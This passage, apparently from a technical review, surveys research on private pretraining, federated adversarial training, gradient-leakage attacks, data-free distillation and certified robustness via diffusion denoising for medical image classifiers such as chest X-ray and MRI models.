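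*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam et al., 2023) gives a reason to expect public data to help even when it differs from the private data. It divides training into two phases, in which the model first finds a good region of parameter space (a "basin") and then the best point within it. Privacy noise does the most damage in the first phase, when the useful gradient may be weak and the noise can push the model into the wrong basin. Pretraining on public data can get the model into a good basin, and training on private data can then find the best point within it.

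Pretraining matters far more with privacy than without. On a task in which language models describe the contents of a table, pretraining raised a standard quality score from 65.73 to 69.46 without privacy, and from 24.25 to 63.19 at a privacy budget of 8. Ganesh and colleagues gave a private CIFAR-10 model a fixed number of training epochs on public data or with little noise, and it did best when all of those epochs came at the beginning. According to *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, Thaker and colleagues (2024) found that public pretraining beats fully private training on images even when the public and private data differ a lot.

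Xu and Chen got less encouraging results when they pretrained networks on upright images and privately fine-tuned them on rotated ones. A larger angle meant a larger shift between the pretraining data and the private data. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91% without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. A smaller network's accuracy fell from 70% to 49%. In their theory, a large enough shift can make pretraining worse than starting from random parameters.

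The experiments used rotated photographs, so they cannot settle what happens with scans. They do suggest that public data helps steadily less as it becomes less similar to the private data. For a hospital, this is a more useful description than a choice between Transfermania and Privacyland.

### Private training on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays provide the best evidence on real medical data. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues pretrained networks on public data, then trained them to detect eight findings using 193,311 X-rays of 45,016 patients from one German hospital. The average AUC was 0.897 without privacy, 0.874 at a privacy budget of 7.89, 0.850 at 1.06 and 0.831 at 0.29, so even a very strict guarantee lowered it by less than 0.07.

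The losses were fairly even across patients. At the strictest privacy budget, the AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.865 for patients under 30 and from 0.882 to 0.813 for those aged 80 and over. On 1,625 CT scans, a private network with a budget of 8 was not significantly worse than an ordinary one at finding pancreatic cancer.

Few hospitals have so many X-rays. The guarantee also covers only single records, and the average patient here had more than four.

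A larger study, *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on the starting weights. It compares five sets of starting weights for one network design, a ConvNeXt with 49.5 million parameters, trained from each set on each of five chest X-ray datasets from four countries, 591,884 images in all. One set comes from DINOv3, a network trained without labels on 1.7 billion web images. Two others come from training on the chest X-rays of MIMIC-CXR, one of them with differential privacy. The first three columns are AUCs averaged over the five datasets, and the last is for VinDr-CXR, the smallest, with 12,000 training images.

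| Starting weights | No privacy | Privacy budget 9 | Privacy budget 1 | VinDr-CXR, privacy budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| ImageNet, with labels | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 | 0.594 |
| DINOv3 | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 | 0.779 |
| MIMIC-CXR, with labels | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.905 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pretrained with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.854 |

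The row for random weights provides the comparison that Tramèr and colleagues had found missing from the earlier evidence for Transfermania. Private training from scratch barely beat guessing, even with tens of thousands of X-rays. Pretraining on photographs or web images therefore helps a lot, and pretraining on other chest X-rays helps much more. Without privacy, pretraining on X-rays beat pretraining on ImageNet by only 0.026. At a privacy budget of 1, the gap was 0.153 on average and 0.311 on VinDr-CXR.

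A hospital with a few thousand scans and no public data from the same field can use only the options in the first three rows. For such a hospital, a network pretrained on varied web images is a better starting point than the usual ImageNet one. On VinDr-CXR, the dataset closest to this size, the web-image network fell from 0.902 without privacy to 0.779 at a privacy budget of 1, while the ImageNet network fell from 0.885 to 0.594. Loosening the budget to 9 helped the ImageNet network considerably (0.764) but the web-image network only a little (0.811).

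The last row addresses the other objection, that pretraining data may be sensitive. MIMIC-CXR consists of patients' X-rays, and pretraining on them with differential privacy protects those patients too. This lowered AUC under privacy by about 0.05, but the result still beat pretraining on web images at a privacy budget of 1 on all five datasets. Hospitals with large archives could publish such networks, so that smaller hospitals could start from a model pretrained in the right field without the larger ones exposing their own patients. Several hospitals could also train one together, with noise added across sites.

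Both X-ray studies measured accuracy and fairness, not robustness. Results on the photographs of smiling faces showed that pretraining can preserve accuracy under privacy without preserving robustness. A natural next experiment would add PGD-perturbed copies of the training images to private fine-tuning from each of these five starting points, then attack the resulting models with AutoAttack.

### Choosing settings when nothing similar is public

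Bu and Zhang found their robust settings by a grid search over clipping bound and learning rate. They describe all the combinations as equally private, which is true of each training run on its own. But a hospital that tries twenty combinations on its own scans and publishes the best model has used the scans twenty times. In the simplest accounting, privacy budgets add up, so twenty runs with a budget of 2 each come to 40. Better accounting lowers this total, but the search still adds to the privacy loss.

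The usual advice is to search on similar public data. For hospital tables, such as lists of diagnoses and laboratory values, similar public data may not exist either. When researchers prepared a private release of Israel's birth registry, they found only one openly accessible birth dataset in the world, from the United States.

*Do You Really Need Public Data?* tests "surrogate" public data, which a language model generates from only the schema, meaning the names, types and permitted values of the columns. The model either writes rows directly or works in stages. In the staged method, it first lists impossible combinations of values (such as a ten-year-old with twelve years of schooling), then proposes which columns influence which others, then writes a program that generates rows accordingly. Because neither method uses private records, generating the data causes no privacy loss.

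The experiments used three sets of survey data, on the US population, disability and workplaces, with privacy budgets from 1 to 16. Pretraining a classifier on surrogate data before private training helped substantially when the private table had fewer than roughly 10,000 records. Pretraining on real public data, such as an earlier edition of the same survey, gave a similar benefit. Two of the private tables had fewer than 1,500 records. To rule out memorisation by the language models, the researchers tested for it and chose private tables that appeared after some of the models' training ended.

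Surrogate data were less useful for choosing settings and for predicting how much accuracy would be lost at a given privacy budget. Choosing settings is the task for which a hospital might want them most. These experiments measured accuracy and the quality of synthetic tables, not robustness. Bu and Zhang's results suggest that robustness would need a separate search for settings, because the learning rate that gave the best clean accuracy was among the worst under attack.

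Scans are harder to replace with synthetic data than tables. A language model can invent plausible patients from a table's schema, but a few lines of text do not determine what a rare tumour looks like in an MRI. An image generator could produce a substitute only if it had learned from similar scans, which the hospital cannot find. The hospital can still test training settings on photographs, for example to discard those that leave a private model with no robustness, and then use a small, stated part of its privacy budget to compare the few that remain.

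## Can hospitals train a robust model together without pooling data?

Hospitals that each have a few thousand scans could use federated learning to train on a more useful number together while every scan stays on site. The extra data matters most for robust training. In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) divided pictures of digits among 50 simulated users. Users who trained adversarially on their own did not get a robust model, because each had too few images.

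### One round of federated adversarial training

In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), a server coordinates the sites:

1. The server sends every hospital the current model.
2. Each hospital runs PGD on its own scans against its copy of the model and trains the copy on the altered scans, often mixed with unaltered ones.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and starts the next round.

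If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ scans and ends its training with parameters $\theta_k$, the new model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k .$$

Suppose a hospital with 4,000 scans moves one parameter to 0.30 and a hospital with 1,000 scans moves it to 0.50. The new value is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34.

If every hospital took one training step on all its scans before sending its model, averaging the models would give the same result as one step on the pooled scans (batch normalisation aside), because every attack would target the same model. In practice, hospitals train for one or more epochs between exchanges. Each hospital attacks its own copy, which has drifted towards its own patients, so its altered scans differ from those an attack on the shared model would produce.

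Sites train this long before averaging mainly to reduce communication, which may matter little for hospitals. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), two radiotherapy centres trained a model together to outline organs in children. With five epochs per round, sending the model back and forth took less than 3% of the training time. Adversarial training would lengthen the local work and shrink that share, so hospitals could average more often with little delay.

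### How much accuracy the split costs

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first study of federated adversarial training. They compared it with adversarial training on pooled images, using PGD for both training and testing.

| Images | Sites | Clean accuracy, pooled | Clean accuracy, federated | Robust accuracy, pooled | Robust accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
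| CIFAR-10 | 51, equal | 75.20% | 70.29% | 38.58% | 35.59% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 51, equal | 89.33% | 88.67% | 80.35% | 69.41% |
| Handwriting (FE-MNIST) | 3,500, unequal | 82.11% | 72.28% | 37.21% | 33.69% |

The handwriting set was the realistic case. Training on it failed when Zizzo and colleagues altered half or all of the images in each batch, but worked when they altered 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that, much as the rising perturbation budget helped Ngnawé and colleagues' networks. Even then, robust accuracy fell by a further 10 to 20% under a stronger test with 100 PGD steps and 40 random starts, and Zizzo and colleagues could not explain why the drop was so large. They also point out that a careful search for good settings is often impossible in a real federation, because nobody can see all the data.

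*Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines why differences between sites' data hurt robustness so much. Suppose one hospital sees mostly pneumonia and another mostly healthy children. Each local model learns its common class well and its rare class badly. Adversarial training skews each model's decision boundary further, because the altered scans are also unbalanced and are harder to fit than the originals. Averaging the skewed models can then produce a shared model that works poorly for every hospital.

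Their remedy changes the loss at each site to

$$\rho\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f_{\text{glo}}(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the local model, $f_{\text{glo}}$ the shared one, $x'$ the altered image and β a constant. The second term resembles the one in TRADES, except that it pulls the local model towards the shared model's answer on the unaltered image, which reflects what the other sites have learned. The weight ρ is larger for images near the decision boundary. To find it, the site counts how many PGD steps each image needs before the model gets it wrong, divides by the total for the batch and subtracts the result from 1. If three scans need 1, 4 and 5 steps, their weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

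The experiments divided CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated sites, either equally or with a different mix of classes at each, and measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with perturbations of about 8/255.

| Training | Clean, equal sites | Robust, equal sites | Clean, unequal sites | Robust, unequal sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.80% | 1.23% | 61.10% | 1.28% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 58.75% | 22.09% | 15.27% | 8.63% |
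| TRADES | 68.58% | 20.89% | 46.30% | 17.85% |
| Decision-boundary method | 72.21% | 24.25% | 52.24% | 21.20% |

TRADES is a fairer comparison for the new method than the 15.27%, because the paper also reports 46.84% for PGD training on unequal sites in what appears to be a similar experiment. Against TRADES, the method gains about six points of clean accuracy and three of robust accuracy. The sites were also tiny, with 500 images each in one of the splits. Models trained at a few hospitals with thousands of scans each would probably drift apart less.

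Sharing a little data between sites can improve accuracy, but hospitals under a confinement rule cannot do it. In *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023) gave each site only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Clean accuracy fell from 66.23% to 57.82%, and robust accuracy fell by about a quarter. Sharing some images between sites raised clean accuracy to 85.04% and accuracy under PGD from 59% to 67%. The 67% seems suspiciously high because it is about the same as the robust accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' best network, though Gowal's group used a stronger attack.

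Real hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how common each disease is. These differences can affect a model's performance even without an attack. In *FedDAG* (2025), a model trained by federated averaging on tumour tissue from four of five hospitals had an AUC between 0.62 and 0.82 on the fifth, depending on which hospital was left out.

### Borrowing robustness from a better-equipped site

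Some hospitals may lack the computers or staff for adversarial training. Hong and colleagues tried to pass robustness to these hospitals through dual batch normalisation, which keeps separate statistics for original and adversarially altered images. A hospital that doesn't do adversarial training has no statistics for altered images, so the server estimates them from the hospitals that do.

The estimate gives more weight to sites whose ordinary statistics are similar to the receiving site's. If $s_j$ is the similarity to site $j$, with a maximum of 1, site $j$'s weight is proportional to $e^{s_j/0.01}$. For two sites with similarities of 0.98 and 0.95, the closer one gets about 95% of the weight. The receiving site then keeps the borrowed statistics fixed and trains the rest of the network on its own unaltered images, partly using those statistics, so that the network learns to work with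 them.

On digits from five sources, robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 62.0% when every site trained adversarially. It was 55.8% when only a fifth of the sites did, which took about 40% of the computation. Under AutoAttack, Hong and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 48.3% with borrowed statistics and 32.9% with plain averaging, at the same clean accuracy. The gap between full and partial adversarial training was wider (35.7% against 28.1%) on larger images in six styles, from photographs to sketches, where the sources differ more. Hospitals with different scanners may be closer to that case.

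The method also has privacy problems. The shared statistics summarise a hospital's images and can leak information about them, and batch normalisation is incompatible with DP-SGD. Hong and colleagues suggested adding noise to the statistics but did not test this.

### Two experiments on medical images

Usynin, Klause and colleagues (2022), in *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?*, combined DP-SGD, adversarial training and compression on CIFAR-10 and on children's chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia. They compressed the finished models by storing each parameter as an 8-bit integer, which made the models about 75% smaller and changed accuracy by at most one point. They replaced batch normalisation, which doesn't work with DP-SGD, and tried privacy budgets of 1.7, 3.4 and 7.0. They tested robustness using ten-step attacks with a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

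Adversarial training improved robustness in every setting, and altering 20% of the training images usually worked best. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by up to 13% for ResNet-18, but by much less under differential privacy, perhaps because the private models were less accurate to begin with. Creating the altered images with PGD took up to eight times as long as with a single-step attack. Using FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, made training 20 times slower and left the models with about 20% accuracy.

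Many of the results come from attacks built on a substitute model of the same design. When the substitute was an ordinary model, the private X-ray model kept about 30% accuracy and the ordinary X-ray model kept 5%. When the substitute had itself been trained with DP-SGD, the attack in some cases fooled the private model almost every time. A hospital that publishes a private model may therefore help attackers fool other private models of the same design. Compression improved robustness to substitute attacks by up to 20%, but made no significant difference against an attacker with full access to the model. Setting up the compression also requires sample images, and Usynin and colleagues used a validation set that they treated as public. A hospital without such a set would have to use private scans, which the privacy guarantee would not cover.

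The experiment says little about averaging across hospitals, since it had only two participants and one of them was the attacker.

Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen (2023), in *Fed-Safe*, simulated three hospitals with unequal shares of 2,870 brain MRI images for training, and did the same with 2,150 images of lymph-node tissue. After averaging, the shared model is attacked and retrained on the results, and the server adds random noise to its parameters before sending it out. The description does not make clear whose images are used for this retraining, which matters because the server in a federation should have none.

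*Fed-Safe* measured how often an attack by one participant changed the predicted label, both on that participant's own copy of the model and on the other hospitals' copies. On one MRI task, at the largest attack setting (0.05, or about 13/255), the attack succeeded 41% of the time on the attacker's own copy and 15% on the others with the added noise, compared with 46% and 27% after ordinary adversarial training. On tissue images, the noise made the attack more successful on the attacker's own copy (65% against 54%) and made little difference on the others. *Fed-Safe* claims a reduction of up to 27% in average success, but the largest drop in its averaged results is 12 points.

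Differential privacy seemed to help further, lowering the attacks' average success rate on MRI from 6.41% to 0.32%. But the rate stayed at 0.31% or 0.32% however strong the attack was, so the model may have given nearly every scan the same label. *Understanding the Interplay between Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Han, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2021) measures robustness by how little predictions change under a single-step attack, and a model that gave nearly every input the same label would look robust on this measure too. In that paper, measured robustness first rose and then fell as each site added more privacy noise.

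### Realistic sites or strong attacks, but rarely both

Newer medical work has not closed the gap. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on top of CLIP's fixed image encoder across five simulated sites, using three MedMNIST datasets. Multi-step attacks severely degraded the classifiers' performance. Because the encoder was fixed, the weakness came largely from the public model, not the federation. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) adds PGD to local training but reports gains in outlining the instruments, not in resisting attacks. Other papers often use "robust" differently. In *FedAgain* (2026) it refers to handling corrupted images and unreliable updates, and in *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI* to handling faulty or malicious updates.

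Outside medicine, *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a defence that improves robust accuracy by about nine points over federated adversarial training on unequal sites. However, it tests only attacks crafted on substitute models, which is too mild a test for a federation because every participant receives the real model's weights.

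| Study | Images | Simulated sites | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | Digits, clothes, CIFAR-10, handwriting | 51 equal, or 3,500 unequal | PGD, 100 steps |
| Hong and colleagues | Digits, mixed pictures | 50 or 30, from different sources | AutoAttack |
| Zhang and colleagues | Everyday photographs and others | 100, different class mixes | AutoAttack |
| Usynin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, chest X-rays | 2 | PGD and FAB, 10 steps |
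| Darzi and colleagues | Brain MRI, tissue | 3, unequal shares | PGD |
| Fime and colleagues | Tissue, CT, kidney cells | 5, one dominant class each | PGD and variants, 10 steps |

No one seems to have adversarially trained a model across real hospitals and then tested it with AutoAttack. The studies that used AutoAttack did not use scans, and those that used scans split a single public collection instead of using several hospitals. Hong and colleagues came closest to real differences between sites, because their sites drew on different sources.

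### What the updates reveal

Even if hospitals keep their scans on site, the gradients they share can reveal what the scans show. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) reconstructed recognisable high-resolution images from such gradients, and found that averaging over several images or training steps does not reliably prevent this. Usynin and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an attacker reconstructed private chest X-rays from a federation with poorly chosen privacy settings.

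Adversarial training can make this worse, for a reason visible in the final layer. Let $r$ be the features of an image with label $y$, and $p_k$ the model's probability for class $k$. The gradient for the weights $w_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\nabla_{w_k} L = \begin{cases} -(1-p_y)\,r & k = y \\ p_k\, r & k \neq y. \end{cases}$$

The update from a single image contains a scaled copy of its features, and an attacker can search for an image that produces them. In a batch, these copies add up. If an ordinary model gives the right class a probability of 99%, that image's features are scaled by only 0.01, and the rest of the batch can hide them. An attacked image might lower that probability to 30%, so its features are scaled by 0.7 and stand out. Robust features are also easier to turn back into a recognisable picture.

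Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, measured privacy leakage on 5,000 ImageNet photographs in batches of 256. They recovered the features of about 3,500 photographs almost perfectly with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but fewer than 1,000 with an ordinary one. Reconstructions from the robust networks often showed the object clearly, while those from ordinary networks were meaningless patterns. Training with a larger perturbation budget increased the leakage.

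These figures are a worst case because the attacker got five tries per photograph, each site took a single training step before sharing, and the method assumes that no two images in a batch have the same label. That assumption is plausible with ImageNet's 1,000 classes but impossible for a pneumonia classifier with two classes and 32 X-rays per batch. With two classes, the final layer's gradients for the two sets of weights are exact opposites, so an attacker can recover only one blend of all 32 X-rays' features from that layer. The gradients of the other layers may still reveal more, and small batches are riskier.

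The best evidence from real hospitals concerns ordinary training. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns brain MRI into CT images, trained across four centres with 79 patients in all. Reconstruction from gradients recovered only coarse anatomy, even with one image per batch. Membership inference, which tests whether a patient's scans were used in training, worked far better, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. The attacker sees each centre's update, has a copy of the patient's scans, and checks whether the update points in the direction those scans would push the model.

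Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel and the server learns only the sum. In the same federation, this lowered the attack's AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56, which Raggio and colleagues call near-random. But 0.23 is not random, since an attacker who knew to reverse the answers would score 0.77. With only two hospitals, the method can't hide their updates from each other, because each can subtract its own from the sum. Secure aggregation also leaves the finished model as exposed as before.

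Hospitals can also distort their updates before sharing them. On chest X-rays, the defence in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) lowered the similarity between reconstructed and original images by 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical. This makes one type of attack harder but doesn't guarantee privacy. If each hospital trains with DP-SGD, its updates carry a formal privacy guarantee, but the model is usually less accurate.

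Hiding updates also makes it harder to catch a participant who cheats. Zizzo and colleagues simulated dishonest sites in a federation that used Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The dishonest sites sent updates that masked the gradients, and the resulting digit classifier appeared to have 81.99% robust accuracy under PGD. When the testers rescaled the classifier's scores, its robust accuracy fell to 0.29%. AutoAttack includes a loss function that this kind of masking does not affect, and every hospital can run it on its own held-out scans without sharing them.

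## Can robustness be added without using the private data again?

A clinic that has only a hospital's published weights, or a research group that has had to delete its scans, cannot run adversarial training on the original data. Both still have the model, any public model they can download, and the new scans they want to classify. They can use these to copy a robust model into a new one, clean each scan before classification, or correct each scan using the model itself.

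### Copying a robust model

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the answers of a larger one, the teacher. It is useful for robustness because small networks gain little from adversarial training alone. The usual methods need the teacher's training images. Public images can replace them, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Thin Air*, point out that results degrade drastically as the public images become less like the private ones. They use a generator that invents the images instead. For a pneumonia classifier, one round would go like this:

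1. The generator turns random noise and a randomly chosen class, say "pneumonia", into an image.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the generator so that the teacher puts the image in that class while the student disagrees with the teacher. The first aim keeps the images close to the missing data. The second finds images from which the student still has something to learn.
3. The generator makes new images, and ten steps of PGD alter them within a budget of 8/255.
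4. The student learns to give the same class probabilities as the teacher on the altered images. It gets five such updates for each update of the generator.

The generator's loss is

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{disagree}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{C\,\bar p},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\bar p$ the teacher's average confidence in its own answers. With ten classes and an average confidence of 50%, λ is 0.2. As the teacher grows more confident about the invented images, λ falls and the generator concentrates on disagreement. Otherwise it would produce only obvious cases, from which the student learns little.

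The method also adjusts the "temperature", a number that divides the class scores before they become probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even and easier to copy. Wang and colleagues set it to the number of classes, $C$, times the average gap between the teacher's and the student's confidence, with a minimum of 1. With ten classes, the temperature is 5 when the gap is 0.5 and falls to 1 when the gap shrinks to 0.1. With two classes, it stays at 1 unless the gap exceeds 0.5, so this part of the method would do little for a pneumonia classifier.

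On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student reached 66.44% clean accuracy and 32.14% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best of eight earlier image-generation methods reached 27.93% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 46.33% clean and 19.19% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network, trained on the real CIFAR-10 photographs, kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The networks differ, but training without the real data clearly reduces robustness a lot.

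A clinic would probably do worse. Wang and colleagues reported each method's student at the point in training when it did best under a PGD attack, and finding that point requires real, labelled images. They also tested only small photographs. However, if the hospital trained the teacher with differential privacy, the same guarantee covers the student, because the copying never uses the scans.

### When the teacher is not robust

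Distillation can pass on only what the teacher has. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, tested this with a simpler way of inventing images. They compared the final-layer weights of the classes to see which ones the teacher treats as similar, and drew plausible lists of class probabilities from that, such as 80% cat and 15% dog. For each list they started from a noisy picture and changed its pixels until the teacher gave those probabilities. The student then learned from 40,000 such pictures without any attacks. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

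| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Answers that the attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 83.03% | 9.62% | 99.87% |
| Its student | 69.56% | 15.24% | 99.86% |
| Robust teacher | 66.99% | 46.53% | 60.86% |
| Its student | 54.38% | 24.92% | 86.62% |

The ordinary teacher's student is not more robust than its teacher, despite its slightly higher accuracy under attack. The last column shows that the attack changed 99.86% of the student's answers, so the student was right both before and after the attack on at most 0.14% of the images. Nearly all of the 15.24% it got right under attack must be images that it had misclassified and that the attack happened to correct. By the same reasoning, the robust teacher's student stayed right on at most 13.4% of the images. Nayak and colleagues conclude that robust teachers pass on "significant robustness", which is generous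 for CIFAR-10, though the student did better on handwritten digits.

With an ordinary teacher, a more promising plan would be to attack the generated images but train the student to match the teacher's answers on the unaltered versions. This is the robust self-training that Carmon and colleagues did with real photographs, applied to generated images. Wang and colleagues did not try it. Its success would depend on how closely images from a model trained on a few thousand scans resemble real scans.

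### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

The other routes leave the weights alone and change what goes into the model. One way to do this is randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of a scan that Wu and colleagues combined with private training. For a classifier $f$ and noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier is

$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f(x+\delta) = c\right], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

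If the most common class has probability $p_a$ and the runner-up $p_b$, then no change to the image smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

in ℓ2 distance can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019, and it holds for any classifier and any attack.

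Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "pneumonia" and 10% "normal". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, the certified radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. The noisy copies form a cloud around the scan. In the worst case, the boundary is flat, 90% of the cloud is on the pneumonia side, and an attacker moves the scan straight towards the boundary. The boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the scan, or 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. Until the scan has moved that far, more than half of the cloud stays on the pneumonia side.

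A radius of 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over a 224×224 greyscale scan, it changes each pixel by about a third of a grey level. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 4/255 moves the scan by about 3.5, eleven times as far. Certifying that distance with the same 90% majority would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would hide the scan completely.

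The exact probabilities are unknown, so the user estimates them from a sample and allows for sampling error. If 100 copies all get the same answer, the user can be 99.9% sure only that $p_a$ is at least 93.3%, which limits the radius to about 0.38 at σ = 0.25. If 10,000 copies all agree, the limit is about 0.80. A clinic can compute these certificates once, on a test set, and use far fewer copies per prediction in daily work.

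### Removing the noise with a public diffusion model

Wu and colleagues prepared their classifiers for the vote by training them on noisy copies, which is impossible once the data are gone. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a public diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. Neither model needs any retraining. For each copy of the image, the procedure is:

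1. Add noise of standard deviation σ.
2. Find the stage $t$ of the diffusion process that has the same amount of noise, which is where $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$, and multiply the image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to match the scale. The diffusion model's noise schedule fixes the values $\alpha_t$.
3. Have the diffusion model estimate the clean image in a single step.
4. Classify the result.

Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise each time. This produces sharper images, but the fine details are often made up. Removing the noise in a single step produces a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original, and the classifiers were more accurate on these images.

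On ImageNet, the combination had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points higher than any earlier method, and a clean accuracy of 82.8%. Its advantage disappeared at large radii. At a radius of 3, its certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues think that very noisy images lead the diffusion model to "hallucinate" content from another class. Certification is also slow. Their CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies a second on a powerful graphics card, so certifying one small image with 100,000 copies took about two minutes.

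### A denoiser that has learned only photographs

These results come from photographs, cleaned by diffusion models trained on the same kind of photographs. Even there the cleaned images differ from the originals. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show where the difference comes from. If ε is the noise in standard units and $\hat\varepsilon$ the diffusion model's estimate of it, the cleaned image is

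$$\hat x = x + \sigma\,(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon).$$

An error of 0.1 in the estimate at a pixel changes that pixel by about 6 grey levels at σ = 0.25 and about 25 at σ = 1. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem called covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the distance between cleaned and original images grew steadily with the noise.

The repair works like adversarial training. It searches for the noise that most confuses the classifier after cleaning, then retrains the classifier on the resulting images. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 62% without retraining, 68% after retraining on randomly noised and cleaned images, and 74% with this method. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so a six-point gap could partly be luck. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the three figures were 45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8%.

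The repair needs the labelled training data. A hospital that plans to delete its scans could do the retraining first, but a clinic that has only the weights is limited to the lowest of the three figures. The mismatch may be larger still for scans, since a diffusion model trained only on photographs would have to remove noise from X-rays. Training a diffusion model on the scans before deleting them would reduce the mismatch, but such models can reveal who was in their training data.

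The best evidence on medical images is more encouraging than this suggests. In *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) applied the same procedure to networks that outline organs and lesions by classifying every pixel. Their diffusion model came from the same 2021 work as Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet denoiser, and they describe such models as trained on "classical images", meaning everyday ones. The test therefore matches the situation of a clinic without public scans, at least for the denoiser.

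The outlines were scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is perfect. The certified score counts only pixels whose labels stay the same under any change to the image within the radius. The table shows the results for one network on a public set of 247 chest X-rays, a fifth of which were used for testing.

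| Noise σ | Certified radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

Segmentation of the large organs held up under heavy noise, but segmentation of the thin collarbones did not. On skin lesions the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.77 over the same range of noise, although the edges became less sharp. The public diffusion model also beat three small denoisers that Laousy and colleagues trained on the X-rays themselves. With fewer than 200 training images, a denoiser trained on X-rays may clean them less well than a model trained on many photographs.

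An earlier method, which trains the outlining network on noisy images, was slightly better at σ = 0.25 but scored almost zero at σ = 1. The comparison favors the diffusion model because the earlier method's network was trained only with noise of σ = 0.25. The guarantees are also weak in practice. Even the largest radius in the table, spread evenly over a 512×512 X-ray, is a change of only a third of a grey level per pixel.

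The collarbone results suggest that denoising scans with a diffusion model could cause problems for a classifier. Finding the lungs requires only their broad shape, which blurring preserves. Small nodules and faint shadows, like collarbones, are easier to blur away, and a diffusion model that removes them makes a sick patient's scan look healthy. Laousy and colleagues left certified classification of scans to future work.

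### Purification and lost detail

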